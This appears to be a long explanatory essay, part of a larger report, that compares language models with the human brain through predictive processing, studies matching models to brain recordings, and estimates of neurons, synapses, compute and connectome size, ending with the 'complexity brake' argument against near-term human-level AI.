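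When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

The difference between 70.3% and 100% shows how much the score depends on the software around a model, which can affect what information is retained and how attempts are tracked. The standard score is the better guide to how well the model performs on its own. Even so, a rise from under 1% to 79% in eight months is hard to reconcile with the view that language models can only repeat what they learned in training. Developers may have trained models on similar games, which would make the test less novel,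 but the model must still work out each hidden game's rules.

These scores support the developers' bet that a model can learn within a session. The games are short, though, and give quick, clear feedback, unlike an election or the first year of a business. When the session ends, the model also loses what it discovered, unless someone saves it in notes or uses it for further training. A person who has worked out ten of these games can use that practice on the eleventh, even a month later.

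## Whether the brain is doing the same thing

In December 2022, four days after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman posted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Critics were saying that language models only recombine text they have seen, and he replied that people do the same. A more careful version of this reply relies on predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by constantly predicting its sensory input.

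The comparison with the brain has a defensive use and a positive use. In the defensive use, a critic says that a language model can't be thinking because it only predicts the next token, and a defender answers that brains learn by prediction too, and brains think. The positive use is an argument that language models will succeed:

1. The brain learns mainly by predicting its input.

2. Learning in this way is what makes people generally intelligent.

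3. Language models learn in the same way, in every respect that matters.

Conclusion: language models will become generally intelligent too.

### Alexander's levels

Scott Alexander made the defensive argument at length in the 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay that discusses how Claude breaks lines. He thinks the critics confuse four levels at which we can describe a system: what designed it, what trained it, what it learned to do, and how its parts do it. In his view, people and language models look much alike on each level.

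| Level | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What designed it | Evolution, which favours survival and reproduction | A company that wants to make a profit |
| What trained it | Predicting the next sensory input | Predicting the next token |
| What it learned | A model of the world, and methods such as carrying the one | Probably a model of the world, and methods of its own |
| How its parts do this | Doughnut-shaped patterns of activity in cells that track location | Twisting curves that track the length of a line |

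Someone who meets a tiger can best predict what they will see, hear and feel next by knowing that tigers pounce and bite. This applies Sutskever's argument about text to the senses. Alexander adds that the person doesn't experience this as predicting sensory input. A child may have learned to add partly because it helped them predict what the teacher would say after "three plus three is", but an adult doing a sum is just adding numbers.

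Alexander makes the same point about evolution. Natural selection shaped human beings for survival and reproduction, yet people don't solve equations by thinking about reproduction, and a monk can choose celibacy with a brain that evolved to reproduce. Calling people "just survival-and-reproduction machines" is true of their origins but describes their thoughts poorly. Alexander believes it is the same mistake to call a language model "just a next-token predictor."

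He considers the evolution analogy slightly off, because evolution corresponds to the company that designs a model, not to the model's training. But it may be the stronger of his two comparisons, because biologists agree that evolution produced the human mind, while neuroscientists still argue about how much the brain learns by prediction. A critic can reply that evolution tested animals against the real world, and that predicting text doesn't demand the same abilities. That could be right, but the critic would need evidence about what text contains.

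### How predictive processing works

The idea has roots in the 1860s, when the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that the brain fills in what the eyes leave out by unconscious inference. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard turned it into a working model of the visual system in 1999. *Language Processing as Cue Integration* describes the design, in which signals travel both up and down a hierarchy of brain areas:

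1. A higher area sends down a prediction of the activity in the area below.

2. The lower area compares the prediction with its actual activity.

3. It sends up only the difference, the prediction error.

4. The higher area adjusts its activity until the error is small. This is perception.

5. Over a longer period, the connections between the areas change so that later predictions are better. This is learning.

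In the simplest case,

error = x − w × r

where x is the activity in the lower area, r is the higher area's current estimate of what is out there, and w is the strength of the connection between them. Suppose x is 10, w is 2 and r is 4. The prediction is 8 and the error is 2. Raising r to 5 removes the error at once. If similar errors keep coming back, w changes as well.

Rao and Ballard's model reproduced a puzzling feature of the brain's visual system, where some cells respond strongly to a short line but weakly to a longer one. Rao and Ballard did not build this effect in. Long lines are common in natural scenes, so the model's higher area can predict the middle of a line from the parts on either side, which leaves little error for the lower cells to send up.

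*A neuro-cognitive model of comprehension based on prediction and unification* extends the same scheme to language. The lowest levels of the hierarchy deal with sounds, the middle levels with syllables, words and phrases, and the highest with meaning. Each level predicts the one below.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston went much further and proposed a single principle for the whole brain, which is that it keeps a quantity called free energy low:

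F = −log p(x) + D(q‖p*)

Here x is the sensory input, and −log p(x) measures how improbable that input is according to the brain's model of the world. A language model's loss on a single token has the same form. The second term is the divergence between q, the brain's beliefs about what caused the input, and p*, the best beliefs its model would allow. An animal can reduce free energy by revising its beliefs, improving its model, or acting, for instance by turning its head until the expected object comes into view. The philosopher Andy Clark has argued that perception, thought and action might all fit within this framework.

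Alexander fairly reports that neuroscientists increasingly see predictive coding, another name for the theory, as a key organising principle of the brain, but the theory is far from established. In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, Antonello (2026) calls the way the brain learns perhaps the most important open question in neuroscience, and presents predictive coding as one prominent theory among several. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) worry that the loosest versions are too vague to test, because it is hard to think of a result that would refute the claim that the brain somehow uses prediction.

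A brain could also anticipate what comes next without learning from its wrong predictions, or it could learn to see by prediction and learn other things differently. The first premise of the positive argument requires that most learning works by prediction, but most of the evidence from language is about whether listeners anticipate words at all.

### Comparing models with brain recordings

Researchers usually give people and a language model the same text, then fit a regression that predicts each person's brain activity from the model's activations. If the regression also predicts brain activity for text it wasn't fitted to, the model and the brain have something in common.

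Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. Ten people had read short passages in a brain scanner, five had listened to stories in one, and another five had read sentences while electrodes recorded directly from their brains. GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, scored close to 100% on the passages and the sentences and 32% on the stories. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to match the brain better, with a correlation of 0.44. Skill at other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, made no difference. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language.

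Recordings are noisy, so Schrimpf and colleagues divided each model's correlation with the recordings by an estimate of the highest correlation any model could achieve. GPT2-XL's score of 100% means that it reached this estimated ceiling, not that it predicted everything the brain did. For the passages, the ceiling was only 0.32, a correlation that accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the signal.

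Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, looked directly for predictions of the next word. They first asked 50 people to guess every word of a 30-minute podcast from the ten words before it. The guesses were right 28% of the time, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". GPT-2 tended to do well on the same words as people did (the correlation was 0.79), and its top guess matched the most common human guess for about half the words.

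Nine people with epilepsy then listened to the podcast while electrodes recorded from their brains. They weren't asked to predict anything. Goldstein and colleagues represented each word as a vector and found that they could use these vectors to predict part of the brain signal up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. The effect was stronger for predictable words. When GPT-2's top guess was wrong, the signal before the word began fitted the guess, and the signal afterwards fitted the word people heard. This looked like direct evidence that brains predict the next word much as GPT-2 does.

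A third study suggested that brains also predict further ahead. In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) used scans of 304 people listening to stories. They tested whether GPT-2's activations for the current word matched brain activity better when combined with representations of upcoming words. The match improved most, by 23%, with a window reaching eight words ahead, or about three seconds. Areas towards the front of the brain seemed to predict further ahead than those that process sound. If this is right, the brain is doing something rather different from standard pretraining, which scores a model only on predicting the next token.

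### What else could explain the match

Antonello and Huth offer another explanation for these results. To predict words well, a model has to learn many useful features of language, such as parts of speech and topics. Any system that understands language needs such features too, whether or not it learned them by predicting.

They tested this with 97 representations from models trained for various jobs, including translation and labelling parts of speech, and with scans of five people who had each listened to about five hours of stories. Like Schrimpf and colleagues, they found that representations that predicted the next word better also matched the brain better. But other measures worked about equally well:

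| What the representation is good at | Correlation with its match to the brain |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.85 |
| Predicting the other 96 representations | 0.86 |
| Predicting the internal state of an English-to-German translation model | 0.78 |

The first row doesn't show that the brain's goal is to predict words. By the same reasoning, the third row would suggest that its goal is to translate them into German, yet none of the five people spoke German fluently.

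Antonello and Huth also compared GPT-2's layers. Later layers are better at predicting the next word, but in the 12-layer version the ninth layer matched the brain best, and the last explained nothing that the ninth did not. A defender of predictive coding could say that the brain predicts meanings rather than particular words. Antonello and Huth find that plausible, but want a version precise enough to test. They regard their results as a reason not to count the match between the model and the brain as evidence for predictive coding, but not as evidence against it.

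Goldstein's early signals also have a simpler explanation, which doesn't require the listener to predict anything. Just before someone hears "Holmes", their brain is often still responding to "Sherlock". Because the vector for "Holmes" helps identify the previous word, a regression can use it to predict the earlier brain activity quite well.

Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, tested this by running the same analysis on things that can't predict. In one test they replaced the brain recordings with the sound of the audiobook people had been listening to. The vector for an upcoming word still predicted the sound before it, and predicted it better when the word was predictable. The same happened with the podcast from Goldstein's study. Removing information about the previous word from each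 vector did not solve the problem, because the regression could learn the connection again from the sound.

Schönmann and colleagues accept that people predict language. People's reading times vary with how predictable each word is, and so does the brain's response after the word appears. But these effects come too late to show that the brain had represented the word before it appeared. Antonello and Huth had raised a similar doubt about an earlier version of Caucheteux's results, which also depend on a regression that includes words people have not yet heard.

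The size of the match is also in question. Schrimpf and colleagues fitted their regressions to a random selection of the data and tested them on the rest, so a test sentence could come from the same passage as sentences used for fitting. Brain activity changes slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so neighbouring recordings are similar. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) built a model that represented only which items were close together in time and contained no information about language. On the same tests, it did about as well as GPT2-XL or better.

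When Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages instead, this simple model's score necessarily fell to zero. GPT2-XL's score also fell but stayed significantly higher, so some of the match is real. Schrimpf had also found that networks with random parameters seemed to match the brain fairly well before any training, but Hadidi and colleagues could explain all of that match from simple properties such as a word's position and how many words people heard or read at a time. They also point out that many other studies of this kind avoid these mistakes.

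Some recent evidence favours prediction. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) compares small models trained in different ways. The model trained on prediction matched people's brain activity, but one trained only by reward to judge whether sequences were grammatical did not, despite its high accuracy. Adding prediction to the reward training restored the match. This is a fairer comparison than ranking 43 models that differ in many ways. It still can't rule out Antonello and Huth's explanation, since predicting a sequence probably requires learning more of its features than judging whether it is grammatical.

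But how well a model predicts text and how closely it matches the brain can also vary independently. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes further training that made the representations of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, significantly worse at predicting brain activity in six people who had read part of *Harry Potter*. BERT's language ability did not decline significantly. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites work in which models trained on 100 million words matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions, although those trained on billions predicted text better. However, *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports that the match improves with model size.

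*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports the most negative result. Jia required a model to beat a long list of controls and to reproduce the pattern of similarities between brains, and none of the 146 comparisons passed. But the standard may be too strict to be informative, because in one of the three main datasets, recordings from one person's brain failed part of the test when Jia compared them with recordings from another's.

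Even a perfect match would leave the positive argument incomplete, because the people in these studies already knew their language. Their brain activity can show how they process a sentence, but not how they learned to.

### Separate networks for language and thought

Most of these studies focus on the parts of the brain that respond to language. Evelina Fedorenko, one of Schrimpf's co-authors, has argued for years that those parts do little else. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) explains that her group found a network on the left side of the brain that becomes active when people read or hear sentences, but not when they work with numbers, interpret other people's actions or figure out what someone else is thinking.

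In 2024 Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued that language is mainly a tool for communication and that people don't need it to think. Part of their evidence came from people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Some can barely understand a sentence but can still do arithmetic or play chess.

This makes the recording studies harder to use in the positive argument. If the studies are right, language models resemble a part of the brain that does not do the reasoning. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls language models the best available models of the human language network, but adds that this network "is not the whole mind". *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* looked for what such models miss in the brain's responses to stories. The gaps that stood out were in social and emotional understanding and in physical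 common sense.

The separation is much weaker evidence against the narrow claim that predicting text is enough. People's reasoning affects what they write, wherever in the brain it happens. Someone who writes "17 × 6 =" will usually continue with 102, and a model has to produce that number to predict the text, even if the writer's language network had no part in working it out. Training on text also doesn't force a model to use all of its parameters for language. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, researchers have applied the neuroscientists' test for the language network to 18 language models and found units that respond selectively to language. Other units might specialise in other things.

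*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* reports that further training GPT2-XL on material about social situations and everyday physics improved its match with the brain. At least some of what was missing could therefore be learned from more text. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that the example of language models shows that strong powers of inference can come from language alone. It adds that this shows only what is possible, since people clearly learn many abstract ideas without the help of language. So a model might learn to reason from text even if no child ever has, but that argument no longer relies on the model's similarity to the brain.

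### Action, drives and backpropagation

Sutton's objections apply to the third premise, that models learn as brains do in every respect that matters. A baby who drops a spoon chooses what to observe next and will keep learning all its life, while a base model does neither.

Living things also have needs. If an animal's only aim were to avoid prediction errors, it could find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston and Clark reply that an animal's model of the world includes being fed and warm, so hunger is itself an error that the animal has to correct. This may rescue the theory, but only by building the animal's needs into what it predicts. A base model has no such needs, and it would do its task equally well if all its text were about an empty room.

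The brain also appears to learn from rewards. Peter Dayan and his colleagues proposed that the chemical dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it received. This is also a prediction error, but it concerns reward rather than what the animal will see or hear next. Reinforcement learning gives language models a signal of this general kind, and lets them act and see the results. The comparison with the brain therefore fits the systems described by the broad claim better than it fits base models.

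Brains and models probably also correct their errors differently. Gradient descent has to determine how much each parameter contributed to the loss, and neural networks do this by backpropagation. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers, multiplying at each step by the strengths of the connections it crosses. The brain probably can't do exactly this, because signals cross a typical synapse in only one direction. The errors would have to return through separate connections with matching strengths, and nobody has found such an arrangement.

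Predictive coding might be a substitute for backpropagation, because each area corrects itself using errors from nearby. James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that, under certain conditions, a predictive coding network changes its connections in nearly the same way as backpropagation would. Nobody knows whether the brain does this. If it uses a different method, that method could be better or worse than backpropagation, so the difference alone doesn't show that language models will fall short. But it might help explain why people seem to need so much less practice than language models do.

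### Why the defensive use is stronger

Evolution selected for something much simpler than thought, and it produced thinking systems. The defensive argument needs only one such case, and this one stands even if predictive processing turns out to be wrong. The critic therefore cannot conclude that a language model is unable to think just because it was trained to predict.

This doesn't show that any particular model thinks. Shannon's table of letter frequencies also predicts text, and nobody supposes that it thinks. The table is a problem for the positive argument too, because if it and a human brain can both make predictions, prediction alone can't be what makes the brain intelligent. The rest of the explanation might lie in the brain's structure, what it has to predict, its ability to act, or hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Until we know which of these are essential, we can't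 say whether language models have what intelligence requires.

The positive argument also needs all three of its premises. If the first has a 60% chance of being true, and each of the others has a 60% chance given that the ones before it are true, the argument has about a 22% chance of being sound. For a base model, 60% seems high for the third premise, because a base model never acts on its input.

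The argument's conclusion could still be true. Language models may reach general intelligence in a way that no brain has. If so, the evidence will have to come from what the models themselves learn and do.

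## Measuring the complexity of the brain

People who doubt that language models can match human intelligence often argue that the brain is far more complex. They could mean that it has more parts, that each part does more, that it performs more computation, or that a full description of it would be longer. Each of these has to be measured separately, and the brain does not exceed language models on every measure.

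### Counting neurons and synapses

The usual figure for the number of neurons in a human brain is 86 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces it to a 2009 study of four brains, from men aged 50 to 71. He works out that the four counts were 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. With so few brains, the 95% confidence interval for the average in men runs from 73 to 99 billion. The only other count he found, of five women aged 71 to 84, gives an average between 61 and 73 billion. Nobody has clearly explained why the counts for men and women differ.

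The number of synapses is even less certain. Researchers usually estimate it by multiplying the number of neurons by the average number of synapses on each. *On human nanoscale synaptome* then halves the result, because every synapse joins two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice. The total is about 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) if each of 86 billion neurons receives signals through 1,200 synapses, and about 10¹⁵ if each receives them through 12,000. *Brain Entropy During Aging Through a Free Energy Principle Approach* gives the lower total.

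In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Reuters' *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals*, the company called it the largest model whose parameters anyone can download. A brain has between 36 and 360 times as many synapses as Kimi K3 has parameters. For Chinchilla in 2022, the ratio was between 1,400 and 14,000. The leading American companies generally keep the sizes of their models secret, so the gap may already be smaller.

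But a synapse is not equivalent to a parameter. A synapse's strength is roughly how much a signal crossing it affects the receiving neuron. This strength changes with recent activity, over periods from less than a second to years, while a model's parameters usually stay fixed, so in that respect a synapse does more. On the other hand, a transformer applies the same parameters to every token in a text, whereas a brain needs separate synapses to detect an edge on the left of the visual field and an edge on the right.

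Many synapses also serve functions that no language model performs. *Brain Entropy* reports that fewer than 20% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that does much of the processing for language and reasoning. Most of the rest are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement.

### What one neuron can do

A unit in an artificial neural network adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total. Neuroscientists long described real neurons in much the same way. But a neuron receives most of its signals on long branches called dendrites, which can process the signals before they reach the cell body.

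In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) measured how complicated a neuron is by training artificial networks to imitate one. They sent random patterns of signals to the synapses of a detailed computer simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex, and recorded when it fired. Each network had to predict from the same signals whether the neuron would fire in each millisecond.

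| Simulated neuron | Network that imitated it well |
|---|---|
| A simple neuron that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold | 1 hidden unit |
| The rat neuron without its NMDA receptors | 1 layer of 128 units |
| The complete rat neuron | 7 layers of 128 units |

Most of the extra complexity came from NMDA receptors, which allow neighbouring synapses to influence one another. These receptors are molecules whose response to a signal depends on the voltage around them. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives five to eight as the number of layers needed to simulate one neuron. *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own centre, the Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Brain Sciences, puts the number of artificial neurons used at about 600 to 900.

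Beniaguev and colleagues warned that this was an upper limit, because a much smaller network might be enough and their training might have missed it. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues found one in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023). They gave their network about 20 internal quantities that fade slowly, as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a real cell. It predicted the same simulated neuron's firing well with about 53,000 parameters, compared with 9.2 million for the original seven-layer network, according to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*. A version that first grouped neighbouring inputs, as a dendrite does, needed about 8,000.

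The choice of imitator therefore changes the answer by a factor of about 1,000. The simulated neuron has 1,278 inputs, so the original network used about 7,200 parameters for each, and the smallest used about six. Multiplying by 86 billion neurons gives

9.2 million × 86 billion ≈ 8 × 10¹⁷ parameters

8,000 × 86 billion ≈ 7 × 10¹⁴ parameters

Both totals are probably too high, since many neurons are smaller and simpler than this one. Beniaguev and colleagues also suggest that learning changes only the input layer of a neuron's equivalent network. Neurons of the same type could then share most of their parameters.

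Some evidence points in the other direction. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* applied the same method to simulations of human and rat neurons. Networks of every size tested imitated the human neuron less accurately than the rat neuron.

All these experiments used simulated neurons, and the original one fed its neuron random signals. They show how hard it is to copy everything a neuron does, but not how much of this behaviour the brain uses to think.

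### A dendrite that computes exclusive-or

Albert Gidon and colleagues passed an electric current into dendrites in slices of human cortex, as Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons* (2020) describes. Their paper, *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, reports that the dendrites produced brief electrical spikes of a previously unknown kind. The spikes were largest when the current was just strong enough to set them off, and a stronger current made them weaker.

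This behaviour could let a single dendrite compute exclusive-or, a function that gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A unit that only adds up its inputs cannot do this. Suppose it fires when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs (0 or 1), w₁ and w₂ are their weights, and θ is the threshold. It must stay silent when both inputs are 0, so θ cannot be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than θ. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ, and the unit fires when both inputs are 1. The human dendrites could avoid this problem because two inputs together can push the current past the level that produces the largest spikes.

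The recordings showed how the dendrites respond to current. The exclusive-or result came from a computer model based on those recordings. In the model, the dendrite spiked in response to either of two inputs but not to both together. Nobody has observed a dendrite doing this in a living person.

The function is also so simple that three ordinary artificial units can compute it. Yiota Poirazi, who helped build the model, already knew that two dendrites could compute it together. ECN Berlin quotes Matthew Larkum, whose laboratory made the recordings, as saying that researchers lack information about how these dendrites work when the whole brain is active. He added that researchers know almost nothing about them in other species, so they may not be unique to humans.

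### How much computation the brain performs

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, tried to estimate how fast a computer would need to be to do any cognitive task as well as a brain. He consulted more than 30 experts and measured speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s, where one operation is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. He considered four methods:

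- The mechanistic method estimates the cost of modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do.
- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already roughly do, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole.
- The limit method uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set a maximum.
- The communication method uses the amount of information that parts of the brain can send one another. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly.

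He relied most on the mechanistic method, and found estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. Three rough assumptions produce that range: the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each synapse receives a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second, and modelling the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 operations.

Low end: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

High end: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The limit method depends on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot perform more than that many operations per second. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the limit.

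Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. He stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. His estimates also assume that somebody has written or trained the right software, which may be the hard part.

Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. If Kimi K3 used all its parameters to write 100 tokens a second, it would perform

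2 × 2.8 trillion × 100 = 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

Most models of this size use only part of the network for each token. The earlier Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each, or 6.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s. One copy of a large model therefore probably does less computation than Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, though a data centre can run many copies at once.

Training a leading language model, however, can take more computation than a person's brain is estimated to perform in 20 years. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, the largest training run in its summary. It also finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so newer models have probably passed that figure. A person of 20 has lived for about 630 million seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, their brain has performed about 6 × 10²³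 operations, roughly one 800th of the number used to train Grok 4. Even at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it has performed about an eighth of that number. This comparison leaves out whatever evolution contributed before the person was born.

### How long a description of the brain would be

A description could explain how to grow a brain or record the state of one particular brain, and these have very different lengths. The instructions for growing a brain are part of the human genome, which has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four possibilities, so it takes 2 bits to record:

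3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits = 775 megabytes

This is an upper limit on the inherited instructions in the DNA sequence, because much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain and some of it is repetitive.

A record of one adult brain would have to include the strengths of its synapses. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues measured synapses in a small piece of rat hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. They estimated that the synapses came in about 26 distinguishable sizes, and a synapse's size is a good guide to its strength. Picking out one of 26 sizes takes log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. If human synapses are similar,

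10¹⁴ × 4.7 bits = 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits = 59 terabytes

The second figure is about 76,000 times the first. The genome contains only 0.00006 bits per synapse, so it cannot specify each synapse individually. It encodes molecules and rules of growth that apply to billions of cells, while chance and experience determine the details. For example, identical twins have almost the same genome but can speak different languages.

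Language models have a similar gap. The program that defines and trains a transformer is short, but Kimi K3's parameters would fill 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each. The genome and the program are hard to compare directly because a genome needs a living cell to carry out its instructions, and a training program needs other software and trillions of tokens of text.

The estimate of 59 terabytes could be far too low. It covers the strengths of the synapses but not which neurons they connect. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a plain list of where every synapse leads would add about 450 terabytes. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic weights. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the anatomy at every time step.

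The estimate could also be too high. Some differences in strength between connections are probably accidental and have no effect on what a person knows or can do. Wiring that follows regular patterns can also be described more briefly than by listing every connection. Nobody knows how short the shortest adequate description would be.

### What wiring maps have shown

Researchers can look for such patterns in a connectome, a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and the synapses between them. To make one, they cut the tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and trace the cells from slice to slice. AI now does most of the tracing.

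The largest map of mammalian brain tissue in the table below covers one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. It comes from the MICrONS project, introduced in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, according to *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. They then cut the tissue into about 25,000 slices and mapped it.

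| Map | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (1986) | 302 | about 7,000 connections |
| Female fruit fly, brain (2024) | 139,255 | over 50 million |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex (2025) | about 200,000 | 523 million |
| Female fruit fly, brain and nerve cord (2026) | about 160,000 | – |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord (2026) | 166,000 | over 300 million |

The mouse figures come from Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*, and the figures for the 2024 fly brain come from FlyWire, the project that mapped it. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* gives the number of neurons in the male fly, and The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* gives the number of synapses. The two fly totals probably differ partly because the projects count synapses differently.

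The fly maps made since 2025 cover a whole central nervous system but contain fewer synapses than the mapped cubic millimetre of mouse brain. That cubic millimetre has less than one 190,000th of the synapses in a human brain. Yet its data take up 1.6 petabytes, about 27 times the estimated space needed to store all the synaptic strengths in a human brain, because the images record far more about each synapse than its strength.

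The maps do reveal regularities, which make the wiring easier to describe. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) found in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* that neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to connect. In the fly, local circuits near the legs and wings control many movements without a central hub in the brain directing them, according to Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and ‘Spinal Cord’*. Google worked on the male fly map and announced it in September in Januszewski and Jain's *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (2026). Comparing this map with the female maps has shown that some neurons occur in only one sex.

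Still, a map does not explain how a brain works. Researchers have had a map for the roundworm since 1986, yet Carlsmith noted in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one in a wide range of situations. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that newer models reproduce specific behaviours, but that most maps include little information about the molecules at each synapse, which affect what the synapse does. Nobody has recorded every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, so researchers cannot fully check a simulation against a real brain.

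### Where the brain is ahead

The table uses Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 for the size and running cost of a model, and Grok 4 for training.

| Measure | Human brain | Language model | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses or parameters | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 2.8 × 10¹² | The brain, by 36 to 360 times |
| Complexity of one neuron or unit | About 8,000 parameters or more to imitate one large simulated neuron | A weighted sum and a simple function | The brain, but nobody knows how much of the complexity matters |
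| Computation while working | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 6 × 10¹² to 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 100 tokens a second | Nobody knows, though probably the brain |
| Computation while learning | 6 × 10²¹ to 6 × 10²⁵ operations by age 20 | 5 × 10²⁶ operations | The model, if Carlsmith's range is right |
| Storage for strengths or parameters | About 59 terabytes | 5.6 terabytes | The brain, by about 10 times |
| Instructions for building it | At most 775 megabytes of DNA | A short program, plus other software and the training text | Nobody knows, because the two are hard to compare |
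| Shortest description of the finished system | Unknown | At most 5.6 terabytes, plus the program that runs it | Nobody knows |

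## Whether a machine must match the brain's complexity

The human brain has far more synapses than Kimi K3 has parameters, and each of its neurons can do more than an artificial unit. Sceptics often conclude from facts like these that human-level AI is a long way off. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The brain is vastly more complex than current models.

2. Its intelligence depends on that complexity.

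3. Nobody knows how to reproduce that complexity in a machine.

Conclusion: human-level AI is far off.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. Human intelligence may depend on the brain's complexity the way a bird's flight depends on its feathers, but a machine could get a similar result by other means. The argument also has to assume that nothing much simpler than a brain could be as intelligent.

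### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves gave the argument its best-known form in a 2011 MIT Technology Review article, *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to far exceed human intelligence by 2045, an event he calls the singularity.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) breaks Allen and Greaves's argument into steps. They argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these was likely by 2045.

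Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. According to the extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, they believed that as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and their theories become more complicated. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their view that the brain's structure gets harder to understand as we learn more. They therefore expected research to slow down, whereas Kurzweil expected it to speed up.

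Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes an argument that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because we would also need to know how the parts work together. That is a good reason to expect that copying a brain will be hard, but aircraft designers never had to simulate a bird.

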